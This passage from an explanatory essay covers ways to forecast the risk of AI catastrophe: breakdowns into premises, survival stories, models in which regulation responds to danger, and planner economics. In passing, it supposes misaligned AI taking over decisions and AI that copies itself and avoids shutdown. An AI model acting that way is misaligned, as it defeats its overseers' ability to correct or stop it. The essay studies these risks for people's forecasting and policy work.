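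The blogger's stages look odd once we consider when each response would happen. Harms points out that a shutdown can be a separate stage from never building superintelligence only if somebody has already built it. An AI that powerful would be hard to catch and stop. People are most likely to survive near misses from weaker systems, and a ban after one of those would belong in the first stage. So some of the hope behind the 60% for a shutdown probably belongs with the 10% for never building superintelligence.

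A second precaution is to list the worlds that could reach a step before estimating it. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, that means asking how misaligned systems came to do a trillion dollars of damage. An invented list might look like this:

| How the damage came about | Share of the worlds that reach this step | Chance that humanity then loses power |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments ignored earlier incidents | 30% | 60% |
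| They took the incidents seriously but kept racing | 40% | 45% |
| One careless developer caused it while the others were careful | 30% | 15% |

The average is about 40%. A forecaster who pictured only the careful majority in the last row would have answered 15%. Writing the list also makes it harder to accidentally imagine a world that would never have reached the step. Carlsmith similarly recommends that a factor linking several premises become a premise itself. In Trump's case, the forecaster should have asked directly how likely Trump was to be an unusually effective campaigner.

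When steps are merged, the same hope can't be counted separately in each of them. Harms would replace the blogger's five stages with two. The first is that people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, and the second is that things might still be fine if they do. The blogger's numbers then give a 64% chance that people either never build it or shut it down in time, and a 7% chance of catastrophe if they do neither. (The match is rough, because the blogger's 60% for a shutdown assumed that alignment had failed.) The overall risk of catastrophe is still 2.6%, but the two numbers are easier to argue about. Harms says that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Removing the first of the blogger's five stages gives a figure for that risk of 2.9%, which is below Harms's threshold.

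Merging steps also has a drawback, since one broad step can hide how much has to go right. Carlsmith thinks three premises are close to the minimum. He separates the claims that the technology arrives, that alignment is hard and that people then fail, and thinks a reasonable person can be unsure about each for different reasons.

Forecasters can also estimate the final outcome directly and compare it with the product of the premises' probabilities. Soares did something similar, estimating the risk with both of Carlsmith's breakdowns. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, although his beliefs had not changed. He concluded that he had not raised his probabilities for the later premises enough to account for the earlier premises being true.

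He suspects that Carlsmith's 5% has the same problem. Giving every step a moderate 50% yields 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six, and 5% is between the two. But if the number of steps determined Carlsmith's answer, his own three-premise version should have produced a much higher probability, and it gave about 5% again. This evidence is limited because Carlsmith already knew his first answer and admits that he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

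A direct estimate is not inherently more reliable than one made by multiplying probabilities. Carlsmith reports that his central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. A small gap between the two kinds of estimate therefore means very little, but a large gap is a good reason to check whether the same hope or fear was counted twice.

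### A ban before building, oversight afterwards

*AI Survival Stories* follows most of this advice. Cappelen and colleagues order their four survival stories as scientific barriers, a ban, alignment, and oversight of dangerous systems. To estimate the total risk, they assume at each story that all the earlier ones have failed.

They explain the method with a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue by boat. The key figure is the chance that the second company sends a boat if the first one doesn't. Suppose each company sends a boat half the time. If their decisions were independent, the castaway would have a 75% chance of rescue. But if bad weather usually stops both, so that the second company sends a boat only 20% of the time when the first hasn't, the chance falls to 60%.

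A ban and oversight are easy to confuse, but the order separates them. A ban works before anyone has built an extremely powerful system, and oversight works afterwards. A frightening accident that leads to a worldwide ban therefore counts only toward the chance of a ban. Anyone estimating the chance that oversight works has to assume that powerful, misaligned systems exist and that governments have failed to agree on a ban or keep one in force.

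Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why a ban might fail, all of which would also weaken oversight: people may not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, companies and countries have strong incentives to keep building it, and they are in a race. A government that doubts the danger is unlikely to pay for very reliable monitoring, and a company in a race will be reluctant to switch off its best system. The four stories could therefore easily fail together, although the paper describes the challenges to them as structurally independent, which is fair as a description of the main difficulty in each.

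The paper recommends using accidents to win political support for a ban, but it also recommends trying very hard to prevent them as part of oversight. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues make clear that they don't want anybody to cause accidents. Still, an accident that is prevented can't frighten people into a ban, so a forecaster who expects good monitoring to stop nearly all accidents should expect fewer bans to result from accidents.

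If someone gives each of four layers of protection a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the overall risk is about 6%. Getting the risk below 1% requires an average confidence of about 68% in each layer. That would be hard to defend for scientific barriers, because the paper considers a period of a few thousand years. Someone who gives those barriers only a 10% chance of working needs about 78% confidence in each of the other three layers to get below 1%.

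In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung raises the opposite worry, that the list of survival stories may be incomplete, which would make the estimated risk too high. He gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, where humanity might survive because aligned systems restrain the misaligned ones.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit but doubt that the limit is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but probably won't.

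They are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth survival story, or to include it under a broader idea of oversight. Either way, a forecaster would have to define the failure of alignment carefully. If it means that no powerful system is aligned, there are no aligned systems to help. If it means only that some are misaligned, aligned systems could still help, but their chances of success depend on how many systems developers managed to align, and the forecaster may already have counted the developers' success as a reason for hope about alignment.

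## How can regulation and caution be built into a quantitative forecast?

Carlsmith, Bentham's Bulldog, and Cappelen and colleagues all directly estimate how likely people's efforts are to fail. A forecaster can also calculate that probability from other quantities, such as how dangerous AI has become, how worried people are and how long they take to act. Economists call a response endogenous when a model derives it this way instead of assuming it in advance.

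### Discounts and scenarios

The simplest method is to estimate the risk with no added effort, then reduce it by a fixed share to account for the human response. If the risk is 30% and people are expected to remove 60% of it, 12% remains. Shah estimates the risk at 10% without longtermists' work and 5% with it, a discount of one half.

A fixed discount is easy to explain, but it stays the same however bad things look. A forecaster who raised the estimate of risk without added effort from 10% to 80% after an alarming year would still cut it by 60%, although governments would presumably do more about an 80% risk than a 10% one. A fixed discount also doesn't account for how quickly the danger develops. People might remove 60% of a danger that grows over ten years but hardly any of one that arrives in six months.

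Another method is to describe separate scenarios and weight them. *AI 2027*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. Researchers at an AI company find evidence that their best system is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, they keep using it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, they slow down and rebuild the system so they can check its reasoning, and a small group of people stays in control.

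Attaching numbers to the endings turns them into a forecast. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed from the point where AI automates software engineering to the point where it beats top experts at nearly everything. Gan (2026) uses this figure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Under one of the policies Gan studies, the risk is 8%. A forecaster who thought full speed 70% likely and this policy 30% likely would put the overall risk at about 55%. If full speed were 40% likely and the policy 60% likely, the overall risk would be about 35%.

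The forecast depends heavily on the weights, which still come from the forecaster's judgement. Stronger evidence of danger would make a slowdown more likely, but the forecast would reflect this only if somebody changed the weights.

### A response that follows the danger

In a fuller model, the yearly risk rises with capability and falls with a response that follows perceived risk after a delay:

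C(t) = kᵗ

u(t) = a × C(t)

p(t) = u(t − L)

R(t) = s × p(t), up to a maximum of m

h(t) = u(t) × (1 − R(t))

P = 1 − (1 − h(0)) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The symbols mean:

- t is the year, counting from 0 when the first dangerous systems appear, and T is the last year of the forecast;
- C(t) is AI capability, which starts at 1 and multiplies by k every year;
- u(t) is the risk of catastrophe that year if nobody responds, and a is its value in year 0;
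- p(t) is the perceived risk that people are acting on, which is the true value of u from L years earlier (or zero if there was no danger then);
- R(t) is the share of the risk that the response removes, s is the strength of the response and m is the most it can ever remove;
- h(t) is the risk that remains that year, if no catastrophe has happened yet;
- P is the total risk over the whole period.

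Suppose a is 1%, s is 10, m is 90% and L is one year, so that a perceived risk of 1% leads people to remove 10% of the danger a year later. All these values are invented. Capability doubles every year on the slower path and quadruples every year on the faster one. To keep the comparison simple, capability stops growing at 16 on both paths.

| Year | Slower: risk with no response | Slower: share removed | Slower: risk left | Faster: risk with no response | Faster: share removed | Faster: risk left |
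|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 1.0% | 1% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 1.8% | 4% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 3.2% | 16% | 40% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 8% | 40% | 4.8% | 16% | 90% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 16% | 80% | 3.2% | 16% | 90% | 1.6% |
| **All five years** | **28.0%** | | **13.3%** | **43.7%** | | **16.5%** |

People respond equally readily on both paths, but on the faster one their information lags further behind the danger, so the risk in the worst year is twice as high (9.6% against 4.8%). No single discount for this response fits both paths, because by the time capability reaches 16, it has cut the risk by about half on the slower path (from 28% to 13%) but only by about a third on the faster one (from 20% to 14%).

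If people took two years to respond instead of one, the five-year risk would rise from 13% to 21% on the slower path and from 16% to 28% on the faster one.

Slower progress can be riskier, though, if nobody responds. Reaching a capability of 16 then carries a 28% risk on the slower path and 20% on the faster one, because the slower path takes five dangerous years and the faster one takes three. This result assumes that danger builds up for as long as dangerous systems exist, which Gan calls state hazard. Gan distinguishes it from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. If all the danger were step hazard, going slowly would add no risk, and any extra time to respond would only help.

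### What economists have derived

Economists have built more elaborate models of the same trade-off. Most include a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best outcome for society and has the power to bring it about.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how much a planner would sacrifice for safety as society grows richer. (This is the same Leopold Aschenbrenner who gave Carlsmith's fifth premise 20%.) They write the yearly risk as:

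δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. β is assumed to be greater than α, so a society can use its extra wealth to become safer without consuming less. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, x halves, and the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it also halves.

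At first the planner gives up no consumption to reduce the risk, because people are poor enough that extra consumption matters a great deal, and the risk rises as technology advances. Later, when people are richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up more consumption and the risk falls. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption shrinks fast enough as people get richer. The standard estimates that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use meet that condition.

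In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. But in the long run the risk falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The mechanism is plausible, but it is too slow to be much use for estimating what governments will do about AI by 2030.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that faster technological growth usually lowers the total risk, partly because society spends less time at each dangerous level and partly because it becomes rich enough to afford safety sooner. Jumping ten years ahead at once would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. They add that the result may not hold if new discoveries create the danger, or if policy is bad enough. In this model, growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation forward, so the result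 isn't an argument against regulation. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) studies a much shorter period. In the model, society faces a single risk of extinction about ten years from now and can spend money until then to reduce it. Jones values a life at $10 million, as American government agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations. In the main version, spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of the risk, and even unlimited spending could remove only half.

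| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP | Risk left | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 22% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% | 33% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 40% |

This response is endogenous because the best amount to spend rises with the danger. As the danger grows, spending rises less than proportionally but removes a larger share of the risk, which is another reason not to use a fixed discount.

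Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These are amounts society *should* spend. Even 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, and Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Anyone who used the table to predict what governments will spend would therefore be far too optimistic.

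Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose first draft dates from January 2025, ask how much risk a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. They split the probability of doom into two routes:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that somebody builds AI able to do all economically valuable work, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, and p₃ is the chance that it is misaligned when it does. p₄ is the chance that an AI that starts out aligned can't correct its goals when they later turn out to be harmful. If all four are 50%, the total chance of catastrophe is about 19%. People can lower any of the four probabilities, but only before the takeover, because Growiec and Prettner assume that people can't interfere afterwards.

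One example, which is not meant as a prediction, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 30% a year if it is aligned and kills everyone immediately if it isn't. The risk that a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year would accept depends heavily on a standard measure of risk aversion. If that measure is 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5 the planner would accept about 0.28%, and at 2 about 0.001%.

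Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, so their planner would tolerate almost no risk. But they point out that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the real decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to gamble or may feel that competition forces them to. This is the closest the paper comes to a prediction, and it suggests the real response would be much weaker than the planner's.

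Gan's model is the most closely tied to current proposals. In it, a regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling of about 1% a month, and that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late. Whenever the risk would otherwise exceed the ceiling, the company has to slow down and move computing power into safety research.

By the end of the period, an unprotected system would carry about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, the work takes at least 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, which leaves the regulator at most 30 months for safety research. The two promises can therefore both be kept only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

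The policy that leaves an 8% risk begins with a period in which the company does only safety research. The company then follows its usual development schedule. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for development instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. Customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan calculates what a regulator could promise but doesn't estimate how likely any regulator is to promise it.

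### Do governments behave like planners?

These models would also serve as forecasts if governments acted roughly as a planner would. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) tentatively supports that assumption. It argues that, in standard models, societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth, and that this seems consistent with data such as the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy.

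There are good reasons to expect countries to do less to reduce risk than a planner would. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* points out that reducing the risk benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to leave it to others. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Both objections apply strongly to AI. Rising wealth probably does make people want more safety, but getting it depends on agreement between competing countries, which the planners don't need.

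### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Forecasts can also change the risk they describe. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is:

r = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8p)

where p is the risk that the public believes in. If everybody believes the forecaster, announcing 60% cuts the risk to 31%, while announcing 5% leaves it at 58%. Only an announcement of about 41% comes true, because 0.6 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.41) is also about 0.41. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

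In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. This works for a single probability because a graph of the actual risk against the announced risk must meet the diagonal line where the two are equal, provided the curve has no gaps.

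If the risk jumps suddenly when the forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no forecast that is correct once announced. Suppose a government bans advanced AI if the official forecast is 30% or more and otherwise does nothing, and the risk is 10% with a ban and 50% without one. Announcing a forecast below 30% makes the risk 50%, and announcing 30% or more makes it 10%, so every possible forecast is wrong. Laws with numerical triggers could cause this problem. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may also fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

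Even if a correct forecast exists, forecasters may not find it by trial and error. Suppose they announce 60%, see that the risk after that announcement is 31%, announce that instead, and keep correcting themselves. In the first example, this does work. Their announcements run 60%, 31%, 45%, 38%, 42%, 40%, 41%, and settle near 41%, because each extra percentage point in the announcement lowers the actual risk by only about half a point.

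If people reacted more strongly, with each extra point in the forecast lowering the risk by 1.2 points, the correct forecast would be 27%, but forecasters who started anywhere else would move further from it with each revision. They would end up alternating between 60%, which frightens people into removing the danger completely, and zero, which brings the danger back in full. A forecaster who knew how people react could announce 27% at once, but nobody knows how people react to forecasts about AI.

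The effect is small for most forecasters, because one person's estimate changes hardly anyone's behaviour. If the public believed the risk was 20%, and an announced forecast of 60% moved that belief only a tenth of the way, to 24%, the risk in the first example would fall from about 50% to 48%. The problem is more serious for an official panel or a consensus among many experts.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts as the solution. Using the two extremes from the paper's first example, a forecaster could say that the risk is 60% if nobody responds and 12% if everybody takes it as seriously as possible. Publishing these figures might change how people respond, but that wouldn't make either figure wrong.

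### Responses that backfire

All of this assumes that more concern leads to less risk. Some responses have the opposite effect.

People may take more risks when they feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously, and that this had cancelled the benefit. Later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose better monitoring halves the chance that any one AI agent causes a disaster. If a company feels safe enough to run 60% more agents, its total risk falls by about 20% instead of 50%. If it runs three times as many, its risk rises by about half.

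People may also relax too early. The five-year example assumes they respond to how dangerous AI would be without their efforts. If they responded only to the remaining risk, each success would weaken the next response, and the total risk on the slower path would be 18% instead of 13%.

Fear of a rival can speed up development, as it does in Tan's model of a race. Jones thinks AI companies reason in much the same way. In the five-year example, a scare that pushed developers from the slower path to the faster one would raise the risk from 13% to 16%, even if the rest of the response stayed the same. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner's finding that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient. People who expect extinction soon have less reason to invest in preventing it.

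If fear raises the risk, several forecasts can all be correct. Suppose two countries stay calm as long as the official forecast is below 20%, which keeps the risk at 10%. Above 20% they begin to race, and the risk climbs steadily until it reaches 50% at a forecast of 40% or more. Official forecasts of 10%, 30% and 50% would all be correct. The 30% forecast is unstable, because a slightly higher one would lead to a bigger race and a still higher forecast the next year. An expert panel choosing between 10% and 50% would partly determine the risk by its choice.

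### Asking forecasters about the response

Surveys and tournaments have mostly asked how likely a catastrophe is without specifying how people respond to the danger. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which the median answer from more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The researchers had to imagine the response for themselves. So did the forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

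The same institute later brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and looked for events that would change their estimates. One of the most useful was independent evaluators finding, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. An estimate given that finding is a conditional forecast, but the condition is mostly about what AI can do, rather than how people react. Greenblatt's estimates, which range from 7% to 75% across five levels of effort, come closer to accounting for those reactions, but they are one person's judgement.

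A good conditional question names an event that everybody will recognise if it happens. It also helps to ask about the response and its effect separately, for example:

- If an AI system acting against its developer's intentions does more than $10 billion of damage before 2029, what is the chance that the United States requires government approval for training the most capable models within a year?
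- If that damage happens and the United States does pass such a law, what is the chance of an incident ten times as costly within the following five years?
- If that damage happens and the United States does not pass such a law, what is the chance of the larger incident?

Considering only cases where the $10 billion incident has happened makes the comparison between the second and third answers fairer. But a more frightening incident would still make both a law and a second disaster more likely.

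The answers can also expose mistakes before anyone knows what will happen. Someone who puts the risk at 5% with a law, 12% without one and 15% overall has contradicted themselves, because the overall figure must lie between the other two.

Conditional forecasts take a long time to score. If a condition has a 10% chance of being met, about nine in ten such questions will never have an answer. Questions about extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to penalize forecasters who wrongly predicted survival. Growiec and Prettner mention this as a reason to suspect that Metaculus forecasts are too optimistic. Smaller incidents and the dates of new laws are more useful subjects because forecasters can learn whether they were right.

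### Why nobody knows the numbers

The values in these models are mostly guesses. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and uses the AI Futures Project's judgements instead. Jones runs simulations in which spending a year's GDP eliminates anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities in their model, so they made up sets of values to match well-known people's totals.

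The record of 2026 can be used to estimate roughly how long responses take, but a model with a single delay has to use the same figure for companies, which reacted within months, and legislators, who take years. The record is almost no help in estimating how much the response reduced the risk, because nobody knows how large the risk was before or after it.

A weak response is also hard to tell apart from a slow one. On the slower path in the five-year example, halving the strength of the response raises the total risk to 21%, and so does delaying it by another year. But if AI progress then sped up to the faster path, the risk would be 22% with the half-strength response and 28% with the delayed one. Forecasters who agreed about everything that had happened so far could therefore still have good reason to disagree about the future risk.

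Waiting for more evidence does very little to show whether people's response reduces the risk. On the slower path, the chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 87% if people respond and 72% if they don't. A forecaster who started out 50% confident that the response was making a difference would be only 55% confident after five safe years.
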